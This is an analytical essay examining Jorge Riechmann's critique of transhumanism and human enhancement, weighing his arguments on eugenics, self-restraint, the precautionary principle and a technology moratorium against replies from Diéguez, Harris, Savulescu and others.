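Some advocates argue that once genetic enhancement is available, parents who refuse it will put their children at a disadvantage and so harm them. Riechmann replies that an army without mustard gas is also at a disadvantage against one that has it, and so is a country without nuclear weapons or its own Wall Street. He says that if everyone keeps removing competitive disadvantages, we will end up going over a cliff.

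This is a good reply when the advantage is competitive, as extra height might be for job applicants. Suppose an enhancement costs a family 4 units of money, risk and trouble. The child gets 2 units of benefit regardless of what other children have, and 5 more if it puts her ahead of them. A family that goes first therefore gains 3 units. Once every family has done it, nobody is ahead, and each family is 2 units worse off than if all had refused. No family can safely drop out, because its child would then fall behind.

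Immunity to HIV, by contrast, benefits a child even if every other child has it, and she can't pass the virus on, so her neighbours benefit too. In the example, the 5 units vanish and the 2 units become a large number. Harris's duty to enhance rests on benefits of this kind, so the comparison with mustard gas doesn't refute it. However, an otherwise sympathetic reviewer for the Progress Educational Trust points out that countless things might improve a person's life, and that a duty to provide them all would be absurd.

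Intelligence falls in between. Savulescu and Kahane imagine a heart patient whose IQ drops from 160 to 140 after surgery. The loss might matter little today, but it would matter a great deal if most people had an IQ of 160, so intelligence is partly a competitive good. Yet a more intelligent population might also cure more diseases, which would benefit everyone. Even where the race is wasteful, mustard gas is an odd example for someone who wants to reject the technology altogether, since governments agreed to ban the gas but kept using chemistry.

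### Eugenics by choice

Riechmann calls enhancement a new eugenics. He recalls that the worst massacres of the twentieth century were committed with the aim, or at least the pretext, of remaking the species. The Bolsheviks dreamed of a New Man and the Nazis of a purified race, and he thinks people should always be on guard when transhumanists offer a technoscientific version of the same project.

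Liberal defenders of enhancement answer that parents, not the state, would make the choices. This is a serious difference, because governments carried out the old eugenics by forcibly sterilising people and, in Germany, by killing them. But in a footnote Riechmann quotes a 2015 paper by Diéguez, who doubts that the difference settles the matter. Diéguez asks whether compulsion was the only frightening thing about the old eugenics, or whether its aims were also wrong. A "genetic supermarket" would still bring in a fixed idea of which traits are desirable, backed by social pressure. It might still divide people into superior and inferior, and encourage the old illusion that a society can solve its problems by selecting who is born.

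Wallis provides some evidence of this pressure, reporting that clinics around the world now preferentially select hearing embryos, without any state having to order it, and that parents who want a deaf child meet widespread disapproval. But uniform choices are not necessarily bad. Few people would find it sinister if parents everywhere chose to spare their children cancer. Diéguez's worry is strongest where parents' preferences mainly reflect fashion or prejudice, as with skin colour. If the state leaves such choices to parents, as the liberal answer proposes, it also has to let Duchesneau and McCullough choose their donor, which some defenders of that answer may not like.

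The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whose book on liberal eugenics Riechmann cites, raises a different objection, that a child cannot consent to her parents' design and may later feel that she is not the sole author of her life. Harris replies that infants do not consent to vaccination either, and that children do not consent to being left unenhanced. His reply works for immunity, which is useful in almost any life a child might choose, but less well for traits her parents chose to make her a concert pianist.

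Despite his doubts, Diéguez does not reject enhancement. In *Transhumanismo*, Diéguez (2017) expects it to be desirable in certain cases, perhaps many, and prefers sensible regulation to prohibition. He borrows Riechmann's word *antropófugos*, but only for radicals who want to produce a new species. He took the same position in an interview with Eva Catalán, *Debemos estar abiertos a la posibilidad de mejoras humanas éticamente aceptables* (2025). He opposes both a free market in modifications and a total ban, and would welcome a few more decades of healthy life. He thinks the main objection is that a rich elite would turn its economic advantages into biological ones. Catalán asked him almost exactly Riechmann's question, how we can choose among improvements without knowing what makes us human. Diéguez answered that people need agreed criteria, but that these can change as technology and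 moral ideals change, so they need not describe a timeless essence.

### The vaccine and the upload

In one passage, Riechmann celebrates the Ebola vaccine that researchers developed in record time in 2014 and 2015, then denounces the attempt to make people immortal by copying their minds into computers. Harris counts vaccination as an enhancement. If Harris is right, Riechmann approves of at least one enhancement and needs to explain how it differs from the ones he condemns.

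The distinction between treatment and enhancement does not help Riechmann much, because an immune system can work entirely within its normal range and still fail to stop a new virus, as *Vaccination against SARS-CoV-2* points out. Some opponents of enhancement reply that a vaccine only makes fuller use of a capacity the body already has, whereas a genetic change would add something new. This distinguishes the Ebola vaccine from an edited CCR5 gene, but both protect people against a virus. If both were equally safe and effective, it is hard to see why a patient should care which one her doctor used.

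Riechmann ends his article with a choice between technology that serves the good life and accepts human limits, and technology that serves domination and accepts none. This test would be unreliable if it judged technology by motives, because a vaccine made for profit protects people just as well. He could also say that the vaccine works and uploading is a fantasy. Diéguez agrees that uploading is science fiction, but that objection doesn't apply to the many enhancements that may turn out to be possible.

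Riechmann's two examples best fit a line drawn at the human condition itself. The Ebola vaccine leaves people as finite as they were, whereas an upload that worked as advertised would have no living body and need not grow old. This line is reasonably clear, and it is close to the one Diéguez draws when he concentrates on changes that would leave people recognisably human. But it puts most of what moderate transhumanists want on the same side as the vaccine, including resistance to cancer, a better memory and good health at 110. Kahane and Savulescu (2013) argue in *Normal Human Variation* that enhancement could change human life radically without taking anyone outside the normal human range, and this line would not rule out such changes. Nor would it rule out Morata's winged people, who would still fall ill, need one another and die.

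## Accepting limits: self-restraint, precaution and a moratorium

Riechmann proposes self-restraint as the alternative to escaping human limits, and in a 2005 article he called it the indispensable key to sustainable development. *Autocontención y humanidad fronteriza* (Barzola Elizagaray, Agoglia and colleagues, 2023) follows the idea through his books and explains why he doesn't expect greater efficiency to be enough. An economy can become more efficient and less sustainable at the same time. If cars use 20% less fuel per kilometre but people drive 40% further, fuel use rises by 12%, so at some point people have to decide how much driving is enough.

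Riechmann draws on Epicurus, the Greek philosopher of pleasure, for a theory of "enough". Epicurus taught that simple tastes satisfy as well as luxury once a person is no longer in want. In November 2026 Riechmann was still citing Epicurus's saying that nothing is enough for someone to whom enough is little, this time against Santiago Muíño and Tejero's promise of abundance. He also takes from Epicurus three rules for a good life, which are frugality without repression, friendship, and an "inner adventure" of contemplation, learning and art. One of his slogans is "Less tourism and more live music", and he would also swap second homes for poetry. He wants people to be more equal as well as more austere, so he would shrink some parts of the economy much more than others.

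Private frugality wouldn't achieve much by itself. A fisherman who halves his catch, for example, leaves more fish for the other boats. Riechmann therefore wants people to set limits together, and he quotes the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis, who called democracy the regime of self-limitation because citizens with no higher authority have to set their own limits. But those who voted against a limit are being restrained by other people, and they might well find frugality repressive if a bare majority imposed it on them.

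### Border humanity

Riechmann calls people who accept their limits "border humanity" (*humanidad fronteriza*). In a passage that Barzola Elizagaray and colleagues quote from his book on Mars, the border human does not want to become a pure spirit, an angel or a machine. She knows she is a body and an animal, that part of her mind is unconscious, and that she lives in one time and place and will die.

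In the same book, Riechmann draws on a poem by the Venezuelan Eugenio Montejo to argue that mortality is worth keeping. *Ética extramuros* needs this argument because its guiding question only takes mortality as given. Riechmann writes that the body someone can love is the mortal body, which lives on what slowly destroys it, and that to refuse this limit is to give up being human.

This argument has some merit, because people do treasure what they know they will lose. But love doesn't seem to depend on how soon the loss will come. Parents whose daughter was likely to live to two hundred would presumably love her no less and still worry about her near deep water. So the argument counts against making people invulnerable, which medicine is nowhere near doing, but has little bearing on slower ageing.

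Another of Riechmann's commitments, reducing avoidable suffering, may even be a reason to favour slower ageing. In a later book he writes that reducing such suffering is one way people can give meaning to life in a universe without any hidden purpose. Nobody can avoid the frailty of old age now, but if a drug made it avoidable, he would have a reason to welcome the drug.

Barzola Elizagaray and colleagues, who work in Argentina, object that nobody needs to design a border humanity, because it already exists among peasants, indigenous peoples and the inhabitants of poor city districts. They rely on a distinction Riechmann also uses, between cultures that live within the capacity of their own territory and cultures that consume other countries' resources. They also dislike his calling capitalism "barbarism" and reserving "civilisation" for people's recognition of one another's humanity. Barzola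 Elizagaray and colleagues would rather reclaim the word "barbarism" and learn from the people whom Europeans called barbarians, because conquerors of Latin America used those two words to justify what they did.

They are surely right that someone in Madrid who wants to live within limits could learn from people who already do. But a small ecological footprint is weak evidence of self-restraint, which has to be deliberate. A family that can't afford a car hasn't decided against having one. The farmers around Valencia are a better example, because they have shared out scarce irrigation water through their own tribunal for centuries.

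### Compassion, education and politics

Instead of enhancement, Riechmann recommends work on oneself that combines compassion, *paideia* (Greek for an education that forms the whole person) and participation in movements for emancipation. He says he tried to develop this approach in *Autoconstrucción* ("self-construction"), a book of essays on "the cultural transformation we need". Self-construction is thus his own programme of human improvement, and he differs from the transhumanists mainly over the means.

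The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu share much of Riechmann's diagnosis. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012) they argue that evolution gave people a morality suited to small groups and the near future, which is inadequate for dealing with climate change or weapons of mass destruction. Riechmann's ethics beyond the walls, which he also calls a "long-distance morality", is meant to correct this. But Persson and Savulescu doubt that education will change people enough in time, so they also want research into drugs or genetic changes that might make people more altruistic.

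No such drug exists, and one that made people more trusting could also make them easier to exploit. Still, Riechmann can't dismiss the idea just because it is technological. Teachers have tried to form good character since the ancient Greeks, yet he himself thinks the resulting civilisation is heading for disaster. He could fairly answer that hardly any society has tried to teach restraint while its economy depended on advertising.

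### We're no angels

Riechmann calls his general attitude an ethics of imperfection, an idea he takes from Hans Jonas through the Spanish philosopher Francisco Fernández Buey. In Jonas's reading of the biblical flood, God regrets having made human beings and decides that justice must be done even if the world perishes. He then relents and makes a covenant with them, settling for less than a perfect humanity. The argument is that if God can accept an imperfect creation, so can people who have power over nature and over one another.

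Riechmann says that "We're no angels" would be an excellent summary of the precautionary principle, and he gives three examples of institutions rigging tests. Spanish post offices found out about supposedly surprise inspections days ahead. Operators of waste incinerators usually measured dioxins for only six hours every two weeks, and could tune their filters and choose cleaner rubbish for those hours. Continuous measurement showed emissions 30 to 50 times higher. Volkswagen installed software that recognised official tests and cleaned up the exhaust only during them. On the road, its cars emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides.

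These cases are persuasive because they require no theory of hubris, only the ordinary wish to pass a test. Riechmann worries that the same thing will happen with nanotechnology, which engineers materials at the scale of millionths of a millimetre. He quotes the Colombian researcher Edgar González, who was appalled that people were putting carbon nanotubes into road surfaces after the experience of asbestos. According to Riechmann, only about 3% of American federal spending on nanotechnology goes to studying the materials' hazards.

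Governments adopted a version of the precautionary principle at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Riechmann's version is to proceed carefully, go around dangerous steps and avoid irreversible situations. This is sensible advice about nanotubes in road surfaces, since builders have other materials. It gives less guidance when delay is also dangerous, as when a patient dies waiting for a drug. Max More has proposed a rival "proactionary principle" that takes such irreversible harm from delay into account.

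### Choosing technologies

Riechmann thinks technology has enormous potential to improve the human condition, and he praises anaesthesia, the bicycle and the washing machine. He wants people to be selective about technology, as the Italian philosopher Roberto Casati is when he welcomes digital photography but considers electronic voting a terrible idea.

A footnote to the same article makes this harder, because in it Riechmann guesses that people could sustain modernised subsistence economies with renewable energy and intermediate technologies, but not high-tech industrial ones. Bicycles might do well in such an economy, but anaesthesia needs pharmaceutical plants, a reliable oxygen supply and specialists with years of training. A society in which most people grow food might not be able to provide all of these. Riechmann would have to explain which industries would survive to keep hospitals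 running.

He then asks what it would take for a society to choose technologies well, and arrives at these conditions:

1. It would exclude from the start any path that leads to immense global risks.
2. It would be a real democracy, in which future generations had strong institutional representation.
3. Living beings other than humans would have strong representation too.
4. It would not be neutral about what sort of people its citizens become. It would form rational, reasonable and compassionate citizens, capable of good decisions about technology.

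Riechmann describes the risks to be excluded as immense, "not to say infinite", but they are better treated as finite. If a catastrophe is infinitely bad, any chance of it, however tiny, outweighs every ordinary benefit. But doing without a technology may also carry a tiny chance of catastrophe, in which case this reasoning rules out both choices. With finite values, the two risks can be compared. Suppose engineered microbes add one in 10,000 to the chance of human extinction this century, while vaccines made with the same techniques subtract two in 10,000. Someone who cares only about survival should accept the techniques, although they carry a global risk.

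In 2016 Riechmann listed artificial intelligence as an unacceptable risk, along with extreme climate change, nuclear war, pandemics, synthetic biology and nanotechnology. He took the list from *12 Risks that Threaten Human Civilisation*, a report by the Global Challenges Foundation and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which was founded and run by Nick Bostrom, a leading transhumanist. Riechmann therefore shares his fear of AI with at least some transhumanists. The report put the risk from AI at between 0 and 10% over a century, against about 0.01% each for synthetic biology and nanotechnology. Riechmann mentions these estimates without giving them, and he devotes his article to the two smaller risks.

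He returned to AI on 8 November 2026, in his article against Santiago Muíño and Tejero. They had written that the essential thing is to remember that technology can be appropriated, meaning that a movement can take it over for its own ends. Riechmann calls this nonsense for anyone with ecological and socialist goals, and asks whether nuclear energy or artificial general intelligence can be appropriated. He plainly thinks not, and he would be right about an AI system that escaped human control, which would serve neither workers nor shareholders. But if people kept control of such systems, it would matter a great deal who owned them.

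Riechmann calls his conditions "pure fantasy" under capitalism, or at least under its neoliberal form. Capitalist countries have in fact gone a little way towards some of them. Wales has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016, and in 2022 the Spanish parliament gave legal personality to the Mar Menor, a polluted lagoon in Murcia, after more than 600,000 people signed a petition. Neither comes close to the strong position he asks for, since the Welsh commissioner can advise ministers but not overrule them. Nor would strong representation guarantee the decisions he wants. An advocate for people not yet born might demand faster research on ageing.

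Riechmann's demand for a state that forms its citizens' characters needs the most caution. He warns against attempts to make a New Man, and admits that people who try to build a better community can also fall into hubris. Schools already teach honesty and fairness without being called totalitarian, but a government that decided which citizens were compassionate enough to vote on technology would go much further, and he doesn't say what would prevent that.

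### A moratorium until capitalism ends

Riechmann concludes that people should overcome capitalism, spend a couple of generations building the conditions for choosing well, and only then decide. He writes, "But until that moment, moratorium!" He doesn't define the moratorium's scope, though the article is about synthetic biology and nanotechnology.

A moratorium would be hard to enforce. If it began before capitalism ended, it would depend on the governments that Riechmann considers too weak to regulate technology. Companies that cheat on emissions tests might also cheat on a ban. Inspectors can sometimes check a ban more easily than an emissions limit, because they only have to find the forbidden thing, but a laboratory that redesigns microbes is much easier to hide than a power station.

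History suggests that narrow moratoriums can work. In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and laboratories complied until a conference agreed on safety rules the next year. Spain halted work on five nuclear reactors in 1984, and electricity customers compensated the companies until 2015. But in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies despite a broad consensus against attempting this. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause their largest training runs for six months, and no leading company did. The DNA moratorium involved few participants, and a state was in charge of the nuclear one. Both happened under capitalism, which counts against Riechmann's view that societies can't choose technologies sensibly under that system.

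The moratorium's scope depends on how its terms are defined. Riechmann quotes two definitions of synthetic biology. The Spanish philosopher Jordi Maiso limits it to designing forms of life that are partly or wholly artificial, while the European Commission also includes redesigning existing biological elements. The Commission's definition would include the Ebola vaccine Riechmann celebrates, because its makers took an animal virus and replaced the gene for its surface protein with one from Ebola. The messenger-RNA vaccines against Covid-19 might have fallen under the bans on both synthetic biology and nanotechnology, since they deliver redesigned genetic instructions in fat particles about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre across. Battery makers also use nanotechnology when they add carbon nanotubes to electrodes.

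Riechmann would probably exempt the vaccines. But someone would then have to decide on exemptions now, weighing benefits against risks in existing, imperfect democracies, which is the kind of decision he wants to postpone. He also cites more modest proposals, such as a 2007 set of principles for nanomaterials that includes mandatory regulation, public participation and manufacturer liability. These would deal with nanotubes in road surfaces without delaying a vaccine.

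A wait of two generations also seems to conflict with his sense of emergency. He says in the title of one essay in *Autoconstrucción* that we should have made the revolution yesterday. Part of the conflict is only apparent, because people can stop doing something dangerous immediately, and an emergency is a bad time for reckless experiments. But if industrial society is about to break down, nobody will have fifty quiet years to build a democracy that represents ecosystems and future generations.

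### A betting slip in a burning house

Riechmann compares people who invest in immortality to a man who sits down to fill in his football pools while his house is on fire. He fears that in what he calls the Century of the Great Test, rapid warming, peak oil and a decline in energy supply will together destroy the conditions for civilised life.

Comparing research on ageing to filling in betting pools during a fire is unfair, because the research takes very little money away from tackling the ecological crisis. Altos Labs, one of the best-funded companies working on ageing, started in 2022 with about $3 billion. The world invested roughly $2.2 trillion in clean energy in 2025, or about $6 billion a day. Unlike a betting slip, research on ageing may also help people who are ill now.

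One of the two dangers he names, a shortage of fossil fuels, would also reduce the other, global warming, because people would burn less fuel. So far the supply has held up, and carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels reached another record in 2025. Solar generation has grown too, from about 250 terawatt-hours in 2015 to more than 2,000 in 2024. The world has had more energy of every major kind, and burning more fossil fuels has made warming worse. His case for urgency is therefore stronger if it leaves out peak oil.

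In a 2018 text quoted by Barzola Elizagaray and colleagues, Riechmann says that renewables could meet the basic needs of today's whole population if people used far less energy and radically reorganised their economies. He doubts whether they can support present overconsumption. He and the economist Óscar Carpintero point out that earlier transitions, from foraging to farming and from farming to industry, all increased the use of energy and materials, whereas this one has to reduce it. That is a good reason to expect a difficult transition, though switching to cleaner electricity itself achieves some of the reduction, since an electric car needs much less energy per kilometre than a petrol one.

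By 2019, according to Barzola Elizagaray and colleagues, Riechmann considered ecological collapse inevitable and thought people should start building a post-oil society. Emilio Santiago Muíño attacked views of this kind in *Contra el mito del colapso ecológico* ("Against the Myth of Ecological Collapse", 2023). Santiago accepts that the ecological crisis is grave, but denies that anyone can deduce the end of industrial society from it and thinks that predicting collapse discourages political action. Riechmann replied that August in an essay named after the joke about looking for lost keys under the streetlamp. In 2026 he still calls "collapsism" a straw man and says the campaign against collapsism harms the whole ecological movement. He observes that Santiago and Tejero now treat human extinction as a real possibility, which he believes they used to rule out.

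The straw man charge is hard to sustain if Riechmann did hold that collapse was inevitable. Admitting that extinction is possible doesn't concede the point either, because Santiago objects to claims of certainty. Riechmann has a stronger case on despair, since he has kept campaigning and writing whatever he expects to happen. But his persistence doesn't show whether predictions of collapse discourage other people, which is an empirical question.

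The answer also affects the moratorium, because laboratories that redesign microbes need steady electricity, pure chemicals and long supply chains, and a general collapse would close them without any law. A moratorium is worth having only if industrial society survives for some decades, and in that case Riechmann needs the elections, parliaments and inspectors that Santiago wants the ecological movement to fight for.
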